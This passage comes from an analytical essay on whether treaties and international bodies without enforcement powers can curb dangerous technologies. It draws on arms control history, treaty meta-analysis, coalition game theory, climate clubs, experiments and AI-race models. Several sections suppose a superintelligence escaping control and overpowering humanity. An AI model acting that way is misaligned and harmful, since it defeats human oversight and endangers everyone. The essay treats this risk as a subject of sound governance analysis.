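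The history of arms control gives the argument some support. SALT II, a US-Soviet agreement of 1979, was not hard to comply with because it left room for the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and states deliberately cheated on it. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Japan built a cruiser 20 per cent heavier than it announced. Vague wording or a lack of capacity does not explain these secret violations.

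Defenders of voluntary agreements reply that a treaty can attract states that already meant to comply and still change what they do. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that treaties can "both screen and constrain", and that selection accounts for little of the disagreement between two earlier estimates of their effects. Duck of Minerva's *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013) describes one way this could happen. Joining an institution may rouse domestic groups that favour compliance, so a government feels pressure at home even if the institution cannot punish it. Groups that stand to lose can organise too.

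The second reply is that shallow agreements can deepen. The ozone convention of 1985 required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol called for halving CFC consumption by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to end it by the same year. Downs and colleagues are unimpressed by the protocol, citing economists who found that it largely recorded cuts countries were already prepared to make.

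They concede that some deep agreements had little enforcement. Treaties around the end of the Cold War made large cuts to nuclear and conventional forces, although the Soviet system was changing or collapsing at the time. They also grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have inspired more cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. But governments can write penalties into a treaty, while nobody knows how to change ideas on demand.

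Both schools claim the rules on oil tankers as a success. From 1954, an international treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but the results were modest because nobody could watch the captains. In 1978 the International Maritime Organization required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, so that oil would not mix with the water they pumped out. Compliance was close to 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to a better rule that authorities could easily check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right. The penalty worked because an inspector in port could find a missing tank before the ship had spilled anything.

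### Evidence from 224 studies

"International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022 by a team led by global health lawyer Steven Hoffman, provides the broadest statistical evidence. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of what treaties had achieved, as Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these studies reported their results in enough detail to combine, co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the team analysed 53 treaties. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade, it converted each result to a Z-statistic, an effect divided by its standard error.

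Treaties on trade and finance achieved their aims. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. Of the four design features it tested in those five areas (complaint procedures, enforcement, oversight and transparency), only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman's policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, concludes that outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

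The studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

This is awkward for the managerial school, which relies heavily on transparency. But the finding has limits that its authors' policy advice passes over:

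- **States choose their enforcement clauses.** Those that accept sanctions may be the ones that already intended to comply. This is the orchestra problem again, and here it weakens the case for enforcement.
- **The team did not test assistance.** Technical and financial help, the main managerial remedy for a lack of capacity, was not among the four features.
- **Two-party treaties are missing.** The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, which leaves out most US-Soviet arms control.
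- **A Z-statistic is not a measure of size.** It rises with the amount of data as well as with the effect, so a small effect in a large study can look stronger than a big effect in a small one.

It is also unclear whether publicity counts as enforcement. The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" among enforcement mechanisms, alongside fines and legal penalties. Poirier gave Nautilus a narrower description, which requires a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. The difference matters because the strong form of the non-coercion doctrine allows a body to name violators but not to penalise them.

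Two other results favour consent. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement clauses, perhaps because trading partners can withdraw market access on their own. Treaties also had their largest effects around the time of signing, and their entry into legal force had no detectable effect. The timing fits the view of Chayes and Chayes that negotiation changes what governments want.

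On balance, the synthesis gives a reason to prefer enforcement where states will accept it. It does not show that reluctant states would still sign a treaty with added penalties, or that the penalties would make them comply.

### Whether penalties keep states out

The argument from participation takes up that last possibility:

1. An agreement on a shared problem works only if the states that matter join it.
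2. Any state may refuse to join.
3. The harsher the penalties, the more a state risks by joining.
4. Therefore harsh penalties keep out states that the agreement needs.

Chayes and Chayes observe that drafters who want every state to join often start with light obligations and tighten them as the parties gain experience.

The weak point is the third premise, because penalties also apply to everyone else. A state that means to comply is safer if its rivals will be punished for cheating, and without that assurance it may not dare to comply. Downs and colleagues find this pattern in world trade. Under the GATT, the earlier trade agreement, a state that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments set up the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they made permission to retaliate automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues believe that governments could not have agreed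 to the WTO's deeper commitments without this change.

Trade may be a favourable case, though. Members gain access to markets, which makes some risk of punishment worth accepting, and other members can withdraw that access. An agreement that only forbids a technology offers a reluctant state no such benefit, so its drafters would have to add one.

Another option is to accept a smaller membership. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaving out states likely to defect might allow the others to set and enforce higher standards, but say they do not know whether states have to choose between depth and breadth. Economists have since studied that choice with coalition models and laboratory experiments.

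### Concentrated power and the first strike

Some defenders of non-coercion care less about whether penalties work than about who would hold the power to impose them:

1. A body able to force the United States or China to obey would need more power than either has.
2. Nobody could then correct the body if it made a serious mistake or if one faction captured it.
3. A power that nobody can correct is a greater danger than most of the harms it would prevent.
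4. Therefore no body should be able to force the great powers.

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, makes a version of this argument. The book's general principle is voluntary cooperation. The chapter is about AI and does not propose an international agency. The main danger it describes is a single AI system coming to dominate the world. It recommends instead that many people, institutions and AI systems hold one another in check. Its model is the United States Constitution, whose drafters divided power to prevent tyranny, even if that meant acting more slowly.

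The Constitution is an odd precedent for doing without coercion, however, because it created a government that can compel its citizens and then limited that power. The chapter paraphrases James Madison, one of the drafters, as saying that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. By that reasoning, an international body could have a limited power to coerce, with separate branches to inspect, judge and act. The reply is that a government can overpower any citizen who resists, but states with nuclear arsenals could fight back while an international body was still trying to gain the same advantage over them.

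Foresight Institute's argument about first strikes concerns this period. Applied to an international body, it runs:

1. A state that expects another actor to gain the power to rule it has a reason to attack first.
2. Several states have nuclear weapons with which to do so.
3. A body on its way to being able to coerce great powers would look like such an actor.
4. Therefore an attempt to build one could start a war.

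In the original version, the actor is an AI or whoever controls it. The danger exists even if no AI could ever take over, because rivals only have to believe that one could.

That version can also support coercion. A state racing to build a dominant AI creates this fear, and a voluntary body cannot stop it. If the rivals trusted a body to halt the race, they would have less reason to strike. The defender can answer that the great powers would accept such a body only if they built it together, step by step, with none facing a sudden loss. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for an atomic authority whose punishments no veto could block.

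The arguments from concentrated power and from first strikes offer little protection to small states. Neither rules out a body that could compel Malaysia but would be far too weak to threaten China. Taken alone, they would support a rule that protects strong states, and extending it to small states requires the argument from legitimacy.

### When one holdout is enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom challenges the assumption that the world can safely leave some actors uncontrolled. He proposes that there is some level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation by default. According to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of the paper, he defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. One of his thought experiments,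 "easy nukes", imagines that individuals or small groups could readily build a nuclear weapon.

Applied to voluntary bodies, the hypothesis gives this argument:

1. If technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely under present conditions.
2. Under present conditions, states have only a limited ability to stop small groups in advance, global governance is weak, and people's motives vary so widely that someone will probably use almost any capability.
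3. Where one actor is enough to cause the devastation, an agreement among all the others does not prevent it.
4. Therefore safety requires the power to stop actors who do not consent.

Bostrom concludes that stabilising a vulnerable world would take much greater capacities for preventive policing and global governance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted a treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, fears a catastrophe of this kind from AI.

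The first premise is the most disputed. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Bostrom's caveat that it is "not a primary purpose" of the paper to argue that the hypothesis is true. Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom's supporters can reply that even a modest chance of devastation would justify precautions, but that reasoning applies equally to a modest chance that worldwide policing becomes a permanent tyranny. The argument therefore needs an estimate of both risks, and no one has a reliable one.

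Policing individuals also differs more from coercing states in practice than it does on paper. In the "easy nukes" case, the danger comes from private people, and a non-coercion rule for an international body does not restrict any government's own police. A government that wants to stop such people but cannot needs money and expertise, which the managerial school would offer. The rule is an obstacle only when a government refuses to act or is itself building the dangerous technology.

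### Risk imposed without consent

In that last case, critics can turn the principle of consent against the state that invokes it:

1. Nobody may expose others to grave danger without their consent.
2. A state that builds a technology capable of causing a worldwide catastrophe, or lets a company build it, exposes everyone else to grave danger.
3. The people in other countries have not consented.
4. Therefore other states may stop the project, and by doing so they uphold the principle of consent.

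In effect, the argument relies on Wertheimer's moral baseline. If a state has no right to endanger the world, others who halt its project take away nothing it ought to have, so by that baseline they do not coerce it.

The first premise is too broad, because every nuclear power station and every flight over a foreign city imposes some risk on people who never agreed to it. It needs a threshold, and someone has to judge when a project crosses it. International law already sets one for ordinary pollution. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in the United States. The tribunal required serious consequences and clear and convincing evidence of injury. A claim against a project that has not yet harmed anyone, and whose danger experts dispute, could not meet that standard.

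Without an agreed judge, each government could call its rival's project intolerable and its own safe, and claim a right to attack. A government could also argue that holding back is dangerous because it delays new medicines or lets a less careful rival develop the technology first.

Those who stress imposed risk can reply that the danger exists despite this disagreement, and that the disagreement is a reason to settle thresholds and methods of measurement in advance. A body with no power to compel could settle them. Its findings would not stop anyone, but they would make it harder for a government to use a claim of danger as a pretext for attacking a rival.

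### Gradual harm and sudden harm

Many of these disputes look different when the harm builds up gradually from the actions of many states, as ozone loss does, than when it comes suddenly from a single actor. The table compares the premises that change most between the two cases.

| Premise | Gradual, shared harm | Sudden harm from one actor |
|---|---|---|
| Few breaches are deliberate | Matters a great deal, because help then cures most of the problem | Matters little, because one deliberate breach is enough |
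| The agreement can survive some breaches | Usually true | False |
| Later punishment deters cheating | True if the punishment outweighs the gain | False if the breach destroys or overpowers the states that would punish it |
| Harsh penalties keep needed states out | A loss, but the remaining members still reduce the harm | Possibly fatal if the missing state can cause the harm alone |
| Nobody may impose grave risk without consent | Hard to apply, because every state imposes some of the risk | Applies directly to the state that builds the technology |

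Chayes and Chayes expect states to demand stricter compliance when the stakes are higher. They compare ordinary treaties to a speed limit, which works even though most drivers go slightly over it. That tolerance makes sense for late reports under an ozone treaty, but not for a weapon that one state could use to devastate the others.

Sudden harm is a problem for the enforcement school as well. In the tariff model, the threat of punishment works because the cheater goes on trading with the state it cheated, and so has future benefits to lose. If a single breach gives the cheater lasting control over its rivals, or kills most of them, the number of periods left in which to punish it, *T*, is zero, and in the model any state with something to gain will cheat. Useful measures against this kind of harm work before the breach, such as inspections and physical limits on equipment like the tankers'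 ballast tanks. States can consent to these in advance, so even the strong form of the doctrine permits them. Compulsion is necessary only against a state that refuses them or expels the inspectors.

The kind of harm does not affect whether the premises about legitimacy are true. A government that does not represent its people does not represent them any better in an emergency, and an international body does not gain a mandate because the danger is great. But a sudden danger does change how much harm can result from respecting a refusal.

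AI could cause both kinds of harm. Fraud and cyberattacks that increase as capable models spread cause gradual, shared harm, and a treaty on them could tolerate some breaches. A developer that loses control of a superintelligent system could cause sudden harm everywhere. States could adopt a non-coercion rule for gradual harms and make an exception for sudden ones, but they would have to agree on which projects the exception covers before anyone had seen the harm. A state with a promising project would have a strong interest in keeping that project out of the exception.

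## Free riding and agreements that hold without force

An international body that cannot punish anyone depends on agreements that states would keep voluntarily. Free riding makes such agreements hard to design. A state free rides when it benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself, as a country does when it keeps burning coal while its neighbours cut their emissions.

An agreement that survives this temptation without an outside enforcer is self-enforcing. It needs internal stability, meaning no member would gain by leaving, and external stability, meaning no outsider would gain by joining. Economists have used these two conditions to work out how large an agreement can grow before free riding stops it.

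### Ten states and a dangerous technology

Suppose ten identical states can each build a dangerous technology. A state that holds back gives up 3.5 but makes every state, including itself, better off by 1. When *k* states hold back, each of them gets *k* − 3.5 and each of the others gets *k*.

If all ten hold back, each gets 6.5, and if none does, each gets 0. But a state that decides alone does better by going ahead whatever the others do, because it saves 3.5 and loses only 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off than if all had held back. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) sees at least some of this structure in fishing for migratory tuna, pollution of the Black Sea and protection of the ozone layer.

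Now suppose that some of the states form a coalition, whose members decide together whether to hold back. Three members would get −0.5 each by holding back, so a coalition of three does nothing. Four members get 0.5 each, so they hold back. A coalition of four meets both conditions:

- **Internal stability.** If one member leaves, the other three give up, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 0.5.
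- **External stability.** An outsider already gets 4. If it joined, it would be one of five members and get only 1.5.

No larger coalition is stable. Five members get 1.5 each, but any of them could leave and get 4, because the remaining four would carry on without it. In a coalition of all ten, each member gets 6.5 and could get 9 by leaving. (A coalition of one or two does nothing, and is stable only in the trivial sense that one more member would not change that.)

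The coalition of four produces a total gain of 26, out of a possible 65. The six outsiders collect 24 of it.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached this kind of result with two models. The first determines the number of signatories, the terms of the agreement and the outsiders' response together. In the second, states interact repeatedly and can punish a breach, but only with punishments they would not later agree to call off. In both models, when many countries share the resource, an agreement achieves little more than states would achieve without one. Likewise, if the example had a hundred states instead of ten, the stable coalition would still have four members, and the agreement would produce only 4 per cent of the possible gain.

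The size of the gains also matters, so the next table keeps the cost of restraint at 3.5 and varies how much each state's restraint benefits every state.

| Value of one state's restraint to each state | Total gain if all ten hold back | Members of the stable coalition | Total gain it produces | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 9 | 4.5 | 90% |
| 1 | 65 | 4 | 26 | 40% |
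| 2 | 165 | 2 | 33 | 20% |

High membership is poor evidence that a voluntary agreement is working, because nearly everyone joins when there is little to gain and the agreement achieves little. If there is a lot to gain, a few members are enough to make restraint worthwhile for themselves, so everyone else can safely stay out.

### Benefits for members and penalties for outsiders

One way to keep all ten states in the coalition is to give members a benefit, worth *e*, that outsiders cannot have. A member of the full coalition then gets 6.5 + *e*, while a state that leaves still gets 9. No state leaves if *e* is at least 2.5.

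A penalty of 2.5 on any state outside the agreement works just as well:

| Arrangement | A state that stays gets | A state that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.5 | 9 |
| Members-only benefit of 2.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Penalty of 2.5 on outsiders | 6.5 | 6.5 |

In the last two rows a state gains nothing by leaving, so the penalty and the withheld benefit have the same effect on its decision. Any difference between them depends on the baseline used to judge whether an outsider is worse off. Compared with the 9 an outsider would get if the members left it alone, the penalty makes it worse off but the withheld benefit does not. Compared with a world with no agreement, where every state gets 0, even the penalised outsider is 6.5 better off.

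A penalty for staying outside an agreement costs almost nothing if it works, because no state stays outside to suffer it, while a benefit for members has to be provided for as long as the agreement lasts. If members simply paid for the benefit themselves, a state that left would also stop paying its share, and the incentive to stay would disappear. The benefit therefore has to be worth more than it costs to provide, and members must be able to withhold it from outsiders. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes access to advanced AI chips, which meets these conditions as long as outsiders cannot make or buy good chips elsewhere.

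Benefits can also be offered to a single reluctant state. In a two-player model of an AI treaty, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race may still prefer to join, under plausible assumptions about the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe. If it does not want to join, the trailing state could offer it concessions.

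### Requiring all ten to join

A minimum participation clause can prevent free riding without an added benefit or penalty. Suppose the agreement takes effect only if all ten states join. Each state then gets 6.5 with the agreement and 0 without it, so each has a good reason to join. No state can free ride, because the agreement doesn't take effect if any state stays out.

But the clause also gives every state a veto. A state could refuse to sign until the others paid it, and it could ask for a lot because the other nine stand to gain 58.5 between them. A state might also refuse because it would really lose by signing. If one of the ten lost 12 through restraint instead of 3.5, the agreement would leave it 2 worse off, and its refusal would block an agreement among the other nine that would be worth 5.5 to each of them.

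The clause is also hard to believe. If one state refuses, the other nine are supposed to abandon the deal and get 0, but they would each get 5.5 if they rewrote the clause and went ahead without the holdout, who would then get 9. A state that expects this will refuse. The coalition of four doesn't have this problem, because if one state leaves, the other three really would be better off giving up.

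Repeating the game does not remove the free-rider problem. In the enforcement school's tariff model, two states can punish each other directly. With ten states, the only way to punish a cheat within the agreement is to abandon one's own restraint, which also hurts the eight other members that complied.

### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus used this weakness to argue for penalties from outside the agreement. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) distinguishes internal penalties, which use only the choices available in the original game, from external ones, which draw on some other relationship. Refusing to cut emissions because another country refuses is an internal penalty. A tariff on that country's exports is an external penalty, and members can aim it at that country alone.

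In his simplest model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. A country with a tenth of the world economy therefore charges a tenth of the efficient price. Letting countries form coalitions without penalties hardly helps. Stable coalitions have two or three members, so ten identical countries would split into five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient price.

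Nordhaus proposed a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested it with C-DICE, a model that divides the world into 15 regions and estimates each region's output, emissions, climate damage, abatement costs and trade. In the model, each region acts only to maximise its own income. Nordhaus tried all 44 combinations of four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, and eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10 per cent. For each combination, he used an algorithm to search for a coalition that no group of regions would gain from joining or leaving.

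Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2 per cent or slightly more was enough to bring in all or nearly all regions. At $50, the club achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gains with a 5 per cent tariff. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. The search found no fully stable coalition for six of the combinations of carbon price and tariff.

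If the other rich countries had joined, the carbon price were $25 and there were no tariff, the United States, for example, would gain $7.0 billion a year by staying out and lose $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would lose $8.6 billion by staying out and gain $35.5 billion by joining, mostly because it could tax imports from the remaining outsiders.

The club fails at high carbon prices because they raise the cost of joining while the cost of the tariff stays the same. In the ten-state example, if restraint cost 6 instead of 3.5, the benefit or penalty needed to keep everyone in would double from 2.5 to 5. This problem could be extreme for an agreement to give up superintelligence, since a government that expects enormous gains from the technology would accept almost any tariff.

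Nordhaus also ran the model with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and no penalties, and every run ended with no agreement. He found that all regions would prefer a club with modest carbon prices and penalties to no club. This includes regions that would stay out and pay the tariff, because they benefit from the members' emissions cuts.

These results depend on generous assumptions. Nordhaus assumes that governments first amend trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, and he warns that the plan could damage the world trading system. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, but doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate. The tariffs work in the model partly because a small tariff enriches the country that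 imposes it, whereas refusing to sell AI chips costs the seller revenue.

A club also has to get started. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that linking trade to another problem produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each country wants to join only if enough others do. In the ten-state example, suppose the members-only benefit comes from trade and is worth 0.5 for each other member. A state that expects nine others to join will join too, because its benefit would be 4.5. A state that expects only four will stay out, because its benefit would be 2, less than the 2.5 it needs. Both full membership and an empty club are therefore stable. In their laboratory tests, linking the issues helped or did harm depending on how much there was to gain from trade.

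### Promises and fines in the laboratory

People do not always free ride when theory predicts they will. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether groups could restrain themselves without an outside authority. They had groups of eight people invest tokens in a shared resource that paid less per token as the group invested more, like a fishery with too many boats. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine another player, and some could do both.

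When each player had 25 tokens a round and players could neither talk to nor fine each other, groups earned 21 per cent of the most they could have made from the shared resource. Repeated discussion raised this to 73 per cent. Fines without discussion raised it to 37 per cent, but only 9 per cent remained after the players paid the fees and fines. Groups that talked once and chose to adopt fines earned the most, 90 per cent after fees and fines.

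Groups therefore did much better with promises alone than with punishment alone. They did best with both, but the members themselves did the punishing, which even the strong form of the non-coercion doctrine allows. The groups that chose fines may also have been more cooperative to begin with. An earlier version of *Covenants With and Without a Sword* notes that, outside the laboratory, fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly monitored one another and punished those who broke their commitments.

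A later experiment tested a milder kind of pressure, in which players judged one another but could not impose fines. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, modelled the experiment on the review process in the Paris climate agreement. They put 195 students in Germany into groups of five. Each student had 5 cheap chips, worth €0.10 each, and 15 expensive ones, worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, so contributing always cost a student more than it returned.

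The game also included a catastrophe that cost every member of a group €20. It was certain if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips. Above 50, its probability fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. Each student would have ended with €24 if everyone had cooperated fully, and with €14.50 if everyone had been completely selfish.

Each group chose a target, the students pledged individual amounts, and then they contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another on the German school scale, after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end.

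In every version, average pledges fell short of the targets and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. The best version, with grades at the end, increased contributions by 19 per cent and cut the average chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent. This difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.112), so chance could explain it.

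Even so, 11 of the 39 groups did well, contributing at least 75 chips. Another 6 contributed 50 or fewer, which made catastrophe certain. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage as a free rider. The successful groups averaged 0.09 free riders and the failed groups 1.66. Students who had been willing to cooperate gave less in the second stage after seeing others free ride, so free riders reduced the total by more than the chips they kept.

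Students playing for a few euros are a weak guide to how governments behave, because governments answer to voters, industries and generals, and can penalize a rival in ways no student could. But even though these students could see exactly what everyone had contributed, which governments often cannot, one or two free riders were usually enough to ruin the result.

### When one defector undoes the rest

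In the ten-state example, benefits add up, so if nine states hold back, they still provide 90 per cent of the safety that ten would. Emissions work roughly like this, since each tonne a country avoids helps a little whatever the others do. For some dangers, though, the least careful participant determines everyone's safety, as the lowest stretch of a sea wall determines whether the town floods.

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) gives the standard definition of what economists call a weakest-link game, in which the smallest contribution sets the value that all players share. A player's best reply is to match the smallest contribution among the others. Giving more is a waste because it doesn't raise the shared value, and giving less lowers that value for everyone, including the player who does it.

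With one change, the ten-state example becomes a game of this type. Restraint is now worth 10 to every state if all ten hold back, and nothing if even one does not. Full restraint still gives each state 6.5, but a state that leaves now gets 0 instead of 9. It therefore has no reason to free ride, and an agreement among all ten is stable without any added benefit, penalty or clause.

The difficulty is now trust, because a state that holds back loses its 3.5 for nothing if any other state does not. Restraint is worth the risk only if the state thinks there is at least a 35 per cent chance that all nine others will hold back. If it judges each of them separately, it must be about 89 per cent sure of each one. With a single rival, 35 per cent would be enough. Weakest-link agreements therefore also become harder with more states, because each additional state might not hold back.

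A race to superintelligence resembles this game if three assumptions hold:

- **One system is enough.** A single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a worldwide catastrophe, and the other states' AI systems could not contain it.
- **The builder suffers too.** The state that builds it cannot protect itself from the result.
- **Governments believe this.** Each capable government thinks the danger outweighs what it could gain by building first.

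If the first assumption fails, partial restraint is still useful and the original example fits better. If the second or third fails, the situation is worse than in either version of the example, because a government that expects to control its superintelligence can expect to gain by building it while others hold back, even though this undoes their restraint. The third assumption is the most fragile, since the agreement depends on the most optimistic government able to build the technology.

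### Formal models of an AI race

Whether a state would rather join a pause or break it depends on how it weighs catastrophe against victory. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple formula for two sides. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence escapes control and kills or overpowers everyone, *W* the value of winning safely, and *D* the harm of catastrophe. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that expects its rival to pause will also pause when

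*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The threshold for *p* is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race becomes what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does and to race if the other races. The harm of losing to the rival does not appear in the formula, because neither side can lose if neither races, but it does affect how much each side must trust the other before it is willing to pause.

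The values are the weak point. One commenter on the post observed that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may see the race as a chance to avoid death, and so value winning very highly.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar conclusion about AI that could replace human thinking in most work. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of going faster, both tend to accelerate. If the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, although they may still race. The basic model assumes that one of the two countries is certain to develop the technology, so it can describe an agreement to go slower but not one to stop. *Equilibrium Strategies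 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, likewise finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and loss of control to its analysis could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a full moratorium. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, and *C* is the cost of catastrophe on the same scale. The model has four possible outcomes, which the paper calls worlds:

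- **Preemption.** Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
- **Trust.** Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise.
- **Subversion.** The state in front pauses, and the state behind races to overtake it.
- **Safe Harmony.** Both pause whatever they expect the other to do.

Under the paper's formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about who would win, are in Preemption until *C* reaches about 1.6. This means catastrophe must be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good before a mutual pause can hold. From there until *C* reaches about 8.9, the states are in Trust, where a pause can hold without force but a race can also persist. Safe Harmony begins at about 8.9. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, a mutual pause becomes possible when *C* is about 0.8.

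If one state has a clear lead and would win an even contest 88 per cent of the time, it pauses once *C* passes about 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The trailing state races until *C* reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. A voluntary agreement would then depend on persuading the trailing state, and the leader's example would not be enough. These thresholds depend on the assumed 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers whose answers vary widely.

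These models all have only two players, which is a reasonable simplification while the United States and China lead the field. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a moratorium harder to sustain, as Barrett found for environmental treaties.

The model by Roussel and colleagues also treats the race as a single decision, but real competitors can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading system gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

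When the risk is low, the companies cannot keep to the pace of safety research, because either would earn more by racing. When the risk is high enough, permanent racing stops being an equilibrium, because a company gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last. In one example in this range, a company with a small lead earns 0.3448 for each unit of its starting profit if it races, and 0.3396 if it briefly slows down while its rival keeps racing. It has no reason to slow down alone, although both companies would earn more if both slowed down. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

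In the middle range, each company can sustain restraint by threatening to race from then on if the other speeds up. This works only if each can detect the other's breach, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a company builds a more capable model and when its rival finds out. With a limited intermediate risk, restraint survives only if the delay is too short for a cheat to build up too large a lead. Restraint can survive any delay if the risk is high enough, but it fails even with a short delay if the risk is too low.

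In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a superintelligence treaty would probably need little enforcement, because the danger is shared and rational leaders who understood it would not want to break the treaty. This is plausible in Safe Harmony, but in Trust it holds only while each government believes the other is complying. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), identifies secret projects by member states and countries outside the agreement as two ways it could fail. It warns that leaders who suspect a secret project may consider ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The draft therefore begins with measures to build confidence and transparency, and adds the full restrictions later.

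## Joining, having a say and leaving

A government consents to a treaty by ratifying it, but ratification doesn't show how free it was to refuse. Participation is voluntary in substance only if the state has a bearable alternative to joining, knows what it is accepting, has a say in later decisions and can leave. Drafters rarely satisfy all four conditions, because the more freely each member can refuse or leave, the less the others can rely on it.

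A country can lose its alternative to joining an agreement without anyone breaking a rule. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes how the United States and the European Communities concluded the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization. They withdrew from the GATT, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the WTO, whose obligations members had to accept as a single package. The GATT let any member leave, so the developing countries lost nothing they were legally owed. But a country that refused the package would have lost the trade terms it had relied on with its largest customers.

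An AI agreement could put outsiders in a similar position if its members controlled nearly all advanced chips and cut off supplies that outsiders already had.

### When an agreement takes effect

Most treaties set a minimum number of ratifications, and the rule they choose determines who can hold up the treaty.

| Agreement | Ratifications needed | Text agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspian Sea environment convention | All five coastal states | 2003 | 2006 |
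| Landmine ban | Any 40 states | 1997 | 1999 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 1997 | 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 2015 | 2016 |
| Nuclear test ban | 44 named states | 1996 | Not in force |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It was negotiated in Geneva by the Conference on Disarmament. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the 44 states named in the treaty are the Conference members that had nuclear power or research reactors. The list was meant to include every state that might be able to build a bomb.

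The Conference decides by consensus, so India was able to block the text there in 1996. The treaty's supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. But the treaty still could not take effect without India, which was on the list of 44. India had already said it would not sign, and it objected that the clause pressured it without its consent.

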